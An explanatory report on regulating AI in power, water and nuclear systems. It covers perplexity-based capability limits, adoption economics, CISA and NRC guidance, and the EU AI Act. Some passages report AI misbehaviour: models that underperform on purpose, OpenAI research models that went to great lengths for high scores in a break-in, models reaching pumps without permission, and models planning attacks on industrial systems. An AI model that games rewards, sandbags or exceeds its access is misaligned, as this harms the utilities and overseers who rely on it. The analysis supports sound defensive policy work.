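They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for perplexity eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, perplexity directly tracks the source of progress.

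Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to the text it actually meets. A model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the correct tokens had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

Suppose a model gives the next three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30. Their average is 1.46, so the perplexity is e^1.46, or about 4.3. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among about 4.3 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

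Researchers usually quote the average itself, which they call the loss or log-perplexity. When they use natural logarithms, they measure it in nats. A loss of 2.0 nats gives a perplexity of 7.39, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.69. Each drop of 0.1 nats cuts the perplexity by about 9.5 per cent.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own losses, which companies normally keep secret. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, so anyone who sets a limit on this scale will have to justify differences of hundredths. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.5 to 2.1 between GPT-4 and the mathematics model.

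Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one such metric and thanks OpenAI for publishing the numbers despite the disadvantage to itself. Perplexity has an advantage over the limit on computing power that Aguirre proposed, because it falls when developers find ways to train better models with the same amount of computing. Developers keep finding such ways, and a limit on computing misses those gains.

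Comparing developers would require testing their models on the same text, which would have to be secret because a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their per-token averages are not directly comparable. Both problems look solvable, but the larger gaps are political. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it.

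### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

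The most serious problem is that perplexity does not measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on Anthropic's reply, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

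Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily cheat by changing how it trains a model, making the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Ordinary capability tests have a similar problem, since a model can underperform on purpose, an ability OpenAI has listed among those it studies. But customers can later discover through use that a model is more capable than its test score suggested, while few of them will ever see its loss.

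The third objection is that under such a limit, developers who could not improve the first stage of training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 fits this worry, because OpenAI's research models had learned by reinforcement to get high scores and went to great lengths to get them.

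Kaplan has an interest in the outcome, since a limit on loss would bind Anthropic as well. Even so, the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to rebut, and it uses a competitor's public models. Pachocki himself concedes in his post that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its perplexity, although it clearly helps the model solve problems. Perplexity might be more convincing as one limit among several. Kaplan would also measure overall ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

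### Can a single score decide what a system may connect to?

Altman and Brockman proposed perplexity as a way to control the pace of development, not to decide what AI systems may connect to. A single number is attractive for their purpose because rival companies can agree on it and outsiders can remember it. But if developers adopt a shared score, utilities and their suppliers will be tempted to use it as a safety rating for connections too.

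An average capability score would be a poor basis for deciding what a model may connect to, because each connection depends on a different ability. A model with internet access is dangerous if it can hack. One that reads an inbox needs the judgement to notice when someone asking for bank details should not have them. One that controls pumps has to handle alarms that occur once in ten years. An average over all three abilities could easily hide a weakness in the one a particular connection requires.

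A higher capability score can also mean either more danger or less. In the water example, a better model made fewer mistakes with the pumps but had a better chance of reaching them without permission. In OpenAI's decoy tests, the more capable Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the reverse of what a ranking by hacking ability alone would suggest. Decisions about what a model may connect to therefore have to account separately for how it tends to behave.

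A model's test score, even a perfect one, does not measure the waterworks the model is connected to. Whether a wrong setting bursts a pipe depends on the pipe, the relief valve and the person on the night shift. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, alongside AI's share of research and the use of computing power. A utility would need its own measure of oversight, such as how many of the agent's work orders an engineer read before signing them.

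An operator could still use a single score to decide when to review a model's connections. A utility's contract might require the supplier to announce any new model that scores above an agreed level, and the utility would then review every connection before switching to the new model. The score should come from tests of the finished model with its tools, because a supplier could spend months training a model to use tools better without changing its pretraining loss.

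## An economic model of gradual adoption, sector by sector

A utility that reviews its connections whenever a stronger model comes out still has to decide whether to connect now or wait a few years. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model that choice for a whole economy, working out when each sector should adopt a promising technology that may turn out to be dangerous. They found that adoption should begin slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and that faster technical progress can be a reason to wait longer.

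### The setting

Each sector in the model uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as disinformation that harms democracy or AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production. If the disaster happens, the sectors using the new technology try to go back to the old one. Some can't, and they suffer damage every year from then on.

Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. An electricity company would be in a similar position if it no longer employed anyone who could run the grid by hand.

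| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| Q_O, Q_N | Quality of the old and the new technology | Equal at the start |
| g_O, g_N | Yearly growth of each quality | 2 per cent; 2.6 or 3.8 per cent |
| α | What a sector produces with the new technology, per unit of quality | 1 |
| δ | Yearly damage in a sector that is stuck, per unit of quality | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
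| η | Chance that a sector cannot go back | 0.5 |
| μ | Belief that a disaster is coming | 20 per cent at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if it is coming | 0.05, an average wait of 20 years |
| ρ | Discount rate, by which later income counts for less | 4 per cent |

The values are rough. For the initial belief, Acemoglu and Lensman took the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10 per cent, and doubled it to allow for lesser disasters.

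### How belief in the danger falls

As long as no disaster happens, the belief falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

This is Bayes' rule in continuous time. Suppose 20 of 100 possible worlds are heading for a disaster, and after 20 years it has struck in about 13 of them. People who have seen no disaster must be in one of the other 87 worlds, of which about 7 are still dangerous, so the probability they assign to being in a dangerous world should have fallen from 20 to about 8 per cent.

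Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is what the sector gains this year by using the new technology. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes and the sector gets stuck. The square brackets contain the loss from being stuck, which is all the future output of the old technology plus all future damage in excess of the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − g converts a stream that grows every year into its present value.

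If every sector could always return to the old technology, η would be zero and each should switch as soon as the new technology was better. Because some can't, waiting has value. A sector that waits loses this year's gain but keeps its choice open and learns a little more about the danger. The gain starts small and the perceived probability of danger starts high, but adopting becomes worthwhile once the gain has grown enough and that probability has fallen enough. Sectors with low δ reach this point first, because damage appears only on the right side of the condition for adopting.

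The whole economy therefore adopts gradually, even though each sector switches all at once. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that adoption eventually speeds up. Once the belief is low, halving it roughly halves the expected damage, which makes the technology acceptable in sectors where a disaster would be about twice as bad.

### Office work and electricity supply

Suppose that a disaster would do yearly damage worth 1.2 times output in offices that are stuck, and 4 times output in electricity supply. With the other values from the table and the new technology growing at 2.6 per cent, the two sides of the condition are as follows, in per cent of what the old technology produces that year:

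| Year | Belief in danger | Gain from adopting | Expected loss, offices | Expected loss, electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 per cent | 0 | 32 | 132 |
| 10 | 13 per cent | 6 | 21 | 91 |
| 21 | 8 per cent | 13 | 13 | 59 |
| 40 | 3 per cent | 27 | 6 | 26 |

Offices should adopt in about year 21 and electricity supply in about year 40, provided that no disaster has happened by then.

The order in which sectors adopt is much more reliable than the dates. The waits are long partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one and its advantage grows by only 0.6 per cent a year. If it were twice as good from the start, offices should adopt it at once and electricity supply in about year 18.

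A sector's ability to go back also strongly affects when it can adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) lets η, the chance that a sector gets stuck with the technology, differ between sectors. If the electricity industry kept enough manual controls and trained staff to cut that chance from 50 to 25 per cent, it could adopt in about year 30 instead of year 40.

An electricity company could apply the same reasoning to its own connections, treating letter-writing like office work and control of the grid like electricity supply. But the calculation leaves out the danger of many failures at once. Acemoglu and Lensman get identical results whether one disaster hits the whole economy or each sector has its own, because they add up expected losses. Anyone who worries about common-cause failure has a further reason to stagger adoption.

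### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent instead of 2.6, offices should adopt it slightly earlier, in about year 19, but electricity suppliers should wait until about year 54.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage rises with the quality of the technology, so faster growth makes being stuck much worse. The future damage is divided by ρ − g_N, which shrinks from 1.4 to 0.2 per cent, making the damage seven times as large. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few missed early years matter relatively little. In offices, where the damage is small, the quicker improvement outweighs both effects.

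The result depends heavily on the assumption about damage. In the appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman assume fixed damages instead, and faster growth then leads to earlier adoption. The same is true in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. They argue that many feared harms grow with capability, since a model that writes better also produces more convincing disinformation. This is less obvious for harms involving physical equipment. A blackout does about the same damage to a city whether a weak or a strong AI system caused it, although a strong one might cause blackouts in more cities.

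### Companies that ignore part of the damage

Solving the adoption condition for δ gives the highest damage at which a sector should adopt:

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − r)/(μλη) − r/(ρ − g_O)], where r = Q_O/Q_N.

Society wants a sector to adopt once its damage δ is below L. A company considers only the damage it would bear itself, γ, and adopts once γ is below L. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that companies which bear only part of the damage adopt too early. In one of their examples, γ is the square root of δ, so electricity companies would bear 2 of the 4 units of damage. They would adopt in about year 29, roughly 11 years too early, while offices would adopt only about a year too early.

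A government could correct this with a yearly tax on using the new technology before a disaster, equal to the expected damage that the company ignores:

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

For electricity supply, the tax would start at about 71 per cent of what the sector could produce with the new technology and fall to about 12 per cent by year 40.

Each sector needs its own tax. A single tax can delay adoption, but it cannot change the order in which companies adopt, which depends on γ. Suppose a law limits the liability of electricity companies so that they bear only 1.1 units of damage, while offices bear their full 1.2. Electricity companies would then adopt first. A uniform tax high enough to delay them until year 40 would delay offices even longer, although offices should adopt in year 21. A single tax can restore the best path only if the sectors that would harm society most would also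 bear the most damage themselves.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox" for cases where sectors would adopt the technology in the wrong order. The government bans the technology until a set date in the sectors where it would do the most damage and leaves the other sectors free to adopt it. They prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation. In the example, banning the technology in electricity supply until year 40 would prevent most of the harm without delaying adoption in offices.

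### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. They call this a simplification and defend it by arguing that many misuses can come to light without widespread adoption. They leave experiments to future work.

Experiments could change the adoption dates a lot. Suppose researchers run a trial that would expose the danger 80 per cent of the time if it exists, and they find nothing. The estimated probability that the danger exists drops at once from 20 to just under 5 per cent. Offices should then adopt in about year 8 and electricity supply in about year 20. For electricity supply, the trial would replace almost 20 years of waiting.

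Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto replied to Acemoglu and Lensman in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024). He assumed that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that if AI is harmful it also does damage of 4 in each. At a 30 per cent chance of harm, one period of use has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so a planner with nothing to learn would refuse. But full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, the planner stops. If it isn't, which has a 70 per cent chance, the planner gains 1 in the second period. Even if later benefits count for only 90 per cent as much, this adds 0.63 to the expected value, which makes early adoption worthwhile.

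This argument holds only if the planner can stop. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that a planner who expected to adopt anyway should go more slowly, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. A planner only slightly too pessimistic to adopt may still want to try the technology on a limited scale.

The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for physical products but poorly where the effects depend on how people respond. Engineers can use a simulated grid to check whether an agent overloads a power line, but they are less likely to learn from it whether night-shift operators will stop watching the screens after a year without trouble.

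Full adoption is a very risky way to learn about a power grid, and Gans argued for small-scale experiments in a newspaper-style article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024). In his formal model, however, a trial covering 1 per cent of uses has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing a harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) allow the chance of learning something to be larger than the trial's share of the users needed for certainty. In one version of their formula, a trial with 1 per cent of those users has a 10 per cent chance of producing useful information, and a trial with a quarter of them has a 50 per cent chance.

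Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. They show that taxes are generally inadequate when developers are more optimistic than society, because the regulator doesn't know how optimistic each developer is and so can't predict its response to a tax. They cite Project Glasswing as a restricted release of this kind, although learning about risks was not its only purpose.

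A trial without incidents can also be misleading, as the trouble-free months before the CrowdStrike outage were. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a developer who grows a little more confident each month only because nothing has gone wrong. The developer may always be just confident enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same information would stop. Under a simple tax, the resulting losses can be unlimited. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a hard cap on how far the technology may spread, which the regulator changes only when its own evidence changes.

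A later paper by the same two economists, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), combines learning from time with learning from use. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge of doing so, given what it knows, and makes that pace the legal maximum. A company that privately learns of a danger can go more slowly. They prove that this rule gives the best guarantee in the worst case, and that it is the only such rule the regulator would not later want to abandon. An electricity regulator, for example, might allow five companies to connect agents to their grids in the first year and, if those five had no trouble, twenty in the second.

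Gans has also studied liability after the fact. According to the abstract of *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability seems less suitable for electricity supply, because a blackout could cost far more than the company responsible could pay.

### When the technology changes during the wait

Acemoglu and Lensman let the technology improve, but they assume that the belief in danger keeps falling until a disaster strikes. Each new AI model can bring new dangers, so years of safe use of one model are weak evidence that a successor much better at hacking is safe. If a new AI model in year 20 raised the belief back to 20 per cent, adoption in electricity supply would have to wait about 14 years longer than in the original example.

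There can also be a commercial reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), by the venture investor Gaurav Tewari, compares deploying now, running a pilot and waiting. A company that builds its procedures around today's AI may capture only part of later improvements. If it would capture half of them, and there is an 80 per cent chance that deploying later would pay, news of faster progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying now, unless the company would learn a lot from deployment. A pilot is better than simply waiting if what the staff learn from it is worth more than it costs.

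Waiting for better safeguards helps only if researchers produce them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced system would pose 57 times the permitted risk without protection. Reducing the risk to the cap would take a developer at least 17 months, even if it used all its computing power for safety research. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so the developer has 30 months in total. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

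Growing computing power reduces the burden of the delay. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety. But the scenario relies on a forecasting group's judgements, and nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

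### What waiting costs

Acemoglu and Lensman count the income that a sector loses by waiting, but they don't count lives separately. The philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which concerns AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom calculates that if such an AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. People alive today would then live longer on average if developers launched it at once, even if it had an almost 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. If it added only 20 years to life expectancy, the acceptable risk would fall to one in three.

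Bostrom's calculations mostly favour delays of less than ten years when waiting makes the launch safer. They count only people who are already alive, and the highest figure assumes an extraordinary medical success. In many of the cases he considers, he would develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, so the delay would come at the point where people connect the system to the world.

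Lives also matter for more ordinary systems, because the old technology isn't always safe. Suppose a use of AI in hospitals could do as much damage as one in electricity supply, but is worth 50 per cent more than the old method from the first day because it saves lives. With α at 1.5 and everything else unchanged, hospitals would adopt it in about year 15 instead of year 40 under Acemoglu and Lensman's condition.

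## Government guidance for operators of power, water and industrial systems

Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives the whole electricity sector one date for adopting AI, but real power companies adopt it one connection at a time. In December 2025 nine government agencies from seven countries published advice on how to do so. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with Australia's ASD and other partners, covers machine learning, language models and agents. It has four principles:

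1. Understand AI. Operators should know how it fails, check that the supplier developed it securely, and train staff to question its output.
2. Consider whether the plant needs it. An established tool may do the job, and AI makes new demands on data, suppliers and old equipment.
3. Set up governance and testing. Everyone involved should know who is responsible for what, and the system should run on test equipment before it goes near production.
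4. Build in oversight and a failsafe. People remain responsible for safety, and critical operations should continue if the AI fails.

CISA illustrates the second principle with a hypothetical generator. Its operator wants a model that predicts failures 30 days ahead, and defines success as cutting downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. An operator that sets such targets beforehand can hold the supplier to them. It may also find that a vibration sensor with a simple alarm would achieve most of the improvement.

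### Language models and safety decisions

Engineers commonly divide an industrial site's systems into levels, from the sensors and valves at level 0, through controllers and control-room screens, to the office network at levels 4 and 5. According to CISA, predictive models that learn from plant data typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and does not forbid anything.

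The advice on safety is firmer. CISA writes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be too unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. Safety here means physical safety, so a language model may still draft maintenance reports.

In a control room, it is harder to separate informing a decision from making it. Suppose a language model summarises forty simultaneous alarms for the engineer on duty. The engineer still makes the decision, but if the summary omits the one alarm that matters, that omission largely determines the outcome. CISA recognises that false information can mislead decision-makers, but does not say whether such a summary is acceptable. A cautious operator would keep the original alarms on the screen beside the summary.

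The agencies give no test score or error rate at which a language model would become acceptable. A supplier could cite the large improvement in models since December 2025, but better average performance does not resolve all of the agencies' objections. CISA also points out that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure and that auditors may be unable to trace the systems' decisions. A supplier would need evidence about rare emergencies, which a high score on ordinary tasks does not provide.

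### Sending data out without opening a way in

A model that predicts pump failures needs the plant's data. The convenient way to supply it is to give the model's computer an account on the control network, so that it can fetch what it wants. The account then stays open day and night, and anyone who takes over the model's computer can use it too. CISA prefers what it calls a push-based architecture. At a waterworks it might work like this:

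1. A computer inside the control network selects the readings that the model needs.
2. It sends a copy to a holding area outside, where the operator keeps a record of what passes through.
3. The model reads the copy there. It has no login and no standing connection to the plant.
4. If the model recommends a change, an engineer decides whether to make it and uses the plant's ordinary controls.

The agencies recommend one-way transfer for data that must reach the business network. This restriction matters little if the model only makes forecasts or gives maintenance advice, but it rules out an AI that changes settings every few seconds.

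The arrangement protects the plant from the model, but the data can still be stolen. Network diagrams and equipment lists stay useful to an attacker for years, and CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers do more precise damage. A utility should therefore send out only readings from the pumps that the model monitors.

### A person in the loop, and a plant that runs without AI

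CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved in the decisions. If a system only makes recommendations, the plant can review them through its existing process for approving changes. A system that acts is harder to supervise, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. CISA and its partner agencies suggest building in points where a person must step in, for example when a reading passes a safety limit or a second sensor disagrees.

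Human oversight helps only while the person pays attention. CISA asks operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a model checks 100 pumps a day, and one check in 1,000 involves a real fault. The model catches 95 per cent of the faults but also raises an alarm for 2 per cent of the healthy pumps. Staff would get about two false alarms a day and one real alarm every ten or eleven days. The supplier could truthfully advertise 95 per cent detection, but fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real, and night staff may stop checking them after a few months.

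Operators should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff must also still know how to run the plant without the AI. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI lose their manual skills, and suggests training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses.

### The nuclear ladder

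The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a scale for how much of a decision people leave to the machine. NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, describes five levels:

| Level | Who decides | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, AI not used | People | Nothing |
| 1, Insight | A person, with a machine's assistance | Optimisation, guidance or office work that does not affect plant safety, security or control |
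| 2, Collaboration | A person, who vets and carries out the machine's recommendations | Recommendations that could affect safety, security or control |
| 3, Operation | The machine, under a person's supervision | Decisions and operations that could affect safety, security or control |
| 4, Fully autonomous | The machine, with no human intervention | Operation, control and adaptation to new conditions |

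The NRC calls the levels notional, and they create no legal duties. It adds that higher levels may need closer scrutiny.

A model's level does not depend on how capable it is. A leading model of 2026 that searches old maintenance reports is at level 1, while a small program that has learned to control a reactor system and does so without supervision is at level 4. A plant can move a model from level 2 to level 3 in an afternoon by removing an approval step. Between levels 1 and 2, only the possible consequences change, because a person decides at both.

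The NRC's terminology does not indicate capability either. According to its *Super Intelligence*, the agency is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" for the same technologies, following an executive order of September 2026. The new term applies even to a level 1 tool that searches manuals.

The NRC also distinguishes autonomy from automation. A reactor's protection system already acts without human approval when a measurement passes a set limit. Engineers wrote that rule and can check it. An autonomous system learns both when to act and what to do from training, so there may be no written rule to check.

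Level 2 is the easiest to misreport. A supervisor who approves every recommendation without reading it is still the official decision-maker, so the plant is still classified as level 2 even though it operates at level 3 with poor supervision.

In October 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The review found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, but Dennis (2025) told the industry in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that it also identified possible gaps in 71 of the guides. One category of gap concerns manual actions that the guides imply but don't state, which matters if a machine is to take over from the operator. An NRC working group favoured various kinds of guidance and ranked new rulemaking among its least preferred responses, given the known uses of AI and the technology's maturity.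 Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, both applicants and the agency find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

### What plants run today

Nuclear companies mostly talk about uses near the bottom of the ladder. The programmes of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* list talks by Constellation on AI-assisted engineering work, by Duke Energy on preparing licence renewals, and by the research institute EPRI on a virtual assistant for the industry. Westinghouse presented a tool for planning fuel arrangement in a reactor core. A national laboratory, not a power company, gave a talk on operating advanced reactors autonomously. Companies choose what to show their regulator, so the programmes are only a rough guide to the systems these companies run.

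Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) describes a team of experienced staff using AI as they review inspection data on a plant's components at two in the morning during a planned shutdown. The AI makes them more confident in their decisions. The review is on the critical path, so any delay prolongs the shutdown. At an assumed price of $50 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $1.2 million in sales for each extra day. Clearing a damaged component by mistake could cost far more, so there is good reason to leave the decision with the team. This use of AI would be level 2 on the nuclear ladder.

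Other industries also use AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to spot early signs of trouble. CISA notes that some modern controllers run small predictive models, for instance to detect anomalies or balance loads. Some plants therefore already have AI in the controllers that run their machinery, but these models cannot generate text or look for a way out of their network.

### Ten models plan attacks

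Operators also have to deal with AI that they never bought. In October 2026 the security company Frenos published tests of how well ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The models received information about a target and had to work out the steps to a set objective. There were nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*:

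| Models | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The best three of the ten | About 90 per cent |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2 per cent |
| Three models that Frenos considered frontier | 17.9 to 31.9 per cent |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2 per cent |

The grouping is confusing because "frontier" usually means the most capable models, yet three models with that label did far worse than the top three. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell why. General ability may be a poor guide to this skill, or some models may have refused part of the work. A journalist could use the study to report either that leading models succeed nine times in ten or that they succeed less than one time in three.

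Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. If Frenos divided the full attempts evenly, each model made about 250, so a score of 36 per cent has a margin of error of roughly ±6 percentage points. The best foreign open-weight model may therefore be no better than the best of the three models that scored 17.9 to 31.9 per cent, though it is clearly better than the American open-weight model.

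Frenos measured planning, and a plan can fail in a real plant. The company also sells security to industrial operators, so it benefits when they worry. But its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a relatively simple set-up and that better tools could have helped the models. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven models on a simulated company network and a simulated industrial control system. It similarly found that performance kept rising as the researchers allowed more computing power per attempt, with no sign of levelling off.

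Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen, and moved physical equipment within minutes. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised outer defence to an industrial control network. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells security services, and a laboratory may lack the defences and watchful staff of a well-run plant. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that models can only write plans.

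Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attacker who used Claude and GPT models in a campaign against Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. One target was a municipal water and drainage utility in Monterrey. Ordinary good password practice stopped the attempt on the utility's control systems, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026).

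Help Net Security also reports that the security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations from the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and those differed mainly in whether the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. This makes the Frenos result more worrying, because a model that can plan an attack may supply some of the knowledge that most attackers lack.

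In August, American agencies warned of an "active threat" from attackers using AI-written tools against a widely used series of Siemens controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The attackers were searching for controllers exposed to the internet.

### What operators can enforce

Only the operator can take such a controller off the internet. An AI developer can filter requests, vet customers and close accounts, but it does not know what equipment a plant has or how the plant connects it. A one-way data link protects against hosted models, downloaded models and human intruders, and the operator does not need to know which it is facing.

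Operators can also make the controller reject settings outside a safe range, whoever sends them. They can give the AI its own identity in the plant's records, as CISA recommends, so that investigators can tell its actions from an engineer's. They can switch the AI off without asking the supplier, provided the fallback works.

Capability still matters to an operator, mainly because of the models attackers can get. Good passwords were enough in Monterrey, but they may not stop a model that can find unknown flaws in the login software. A utility can decide how much authority to give its own AI based on the job, as the nuclear ladder does. How strong its barriers need to be depends on the best model an attacker could use, even if the utility runs no AI.

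Developers see requests from many customers, so they may notice someone preparing the same attack against several utilities, while each utility sees only its own network.

### Small utilities and unrequested AI

Much of the guidance assumes a large organisation. CISA wants senior leaders, engineering and AI experts, and a cybersecurity team to help govern AI, but in a small town one person may run the plant and also look after the office equipment. Keeping one operator on watch at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. A waterworks with three operators cannot keep a person in the loop all night, so it should probably not let AI control the pumps then.

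Sabin reports that many operators lack staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt services. The White House, AI companies and security organisations have started programmes to help with costs and resources, and Project Glasswing gave some utilities access to a model that finds flaws. A utility without staff to install a free tool would do better to start with the cheapest measures, such as taking remote logins off the open internet and practising operating the pumps manually.

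The guidance is also voluntary, as CISA states in its disclaimer. A nuclear plant must still meet the conditions of its licence, whatever its AI's capability level. A small factory may have no regulator who asks about AI. A buyer can give the guidance some force by copying it into a contract.

Contracts matter particularly because some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A utility that decided against AI could therefore acquire it by replacing a worn-out controller, and open a new route into its network. CISA advises operators to demand details of any AI features and where the models run. It also advises them to ask whether the product can work without constant access to the internet or the supplier's cloud, and to specify when they can turn the AI off. The supplier should tell them if it finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate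 action.

A national power company can insist on such terms, but a town that buys one controller every ten years probably can't. It may have to choose between an old controller that no longer gets security updates and a new one with a connection it did not want. Small utilities could bargain better if they bought together. A government could also make the bargaining unnecessary by requiring every supplier to include an off switch.

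## The EU AI Act and China's framework: grading by place of use and reach

CISA's guidance is voluntary, but the European Union has turned some of the same concerns into law. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets duties for AI systems that protect water, power and traffic, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. Separate rules for developers of general-purpose models depend partly on how many businesses use a model. In September 2025, China published an advisory framework that also grades AI by where and how widely people use it.

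### Safety components in the water supply

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems meant as "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure", road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024). The Act lists these systems because, according to *Recital 55* in its preamble, their failure may endanger many people's lives and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity.

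*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system on this list is high-risk if people use it in a listed area for a listed purpose. The model's capability doesn't affect the classification. The same duties apply to a simple program that raises an alarm when water pressure drops and to a leading 2026 model doing the same job. If a waterworks uses the leading model only to answer customers' emails, these duties don't apply.

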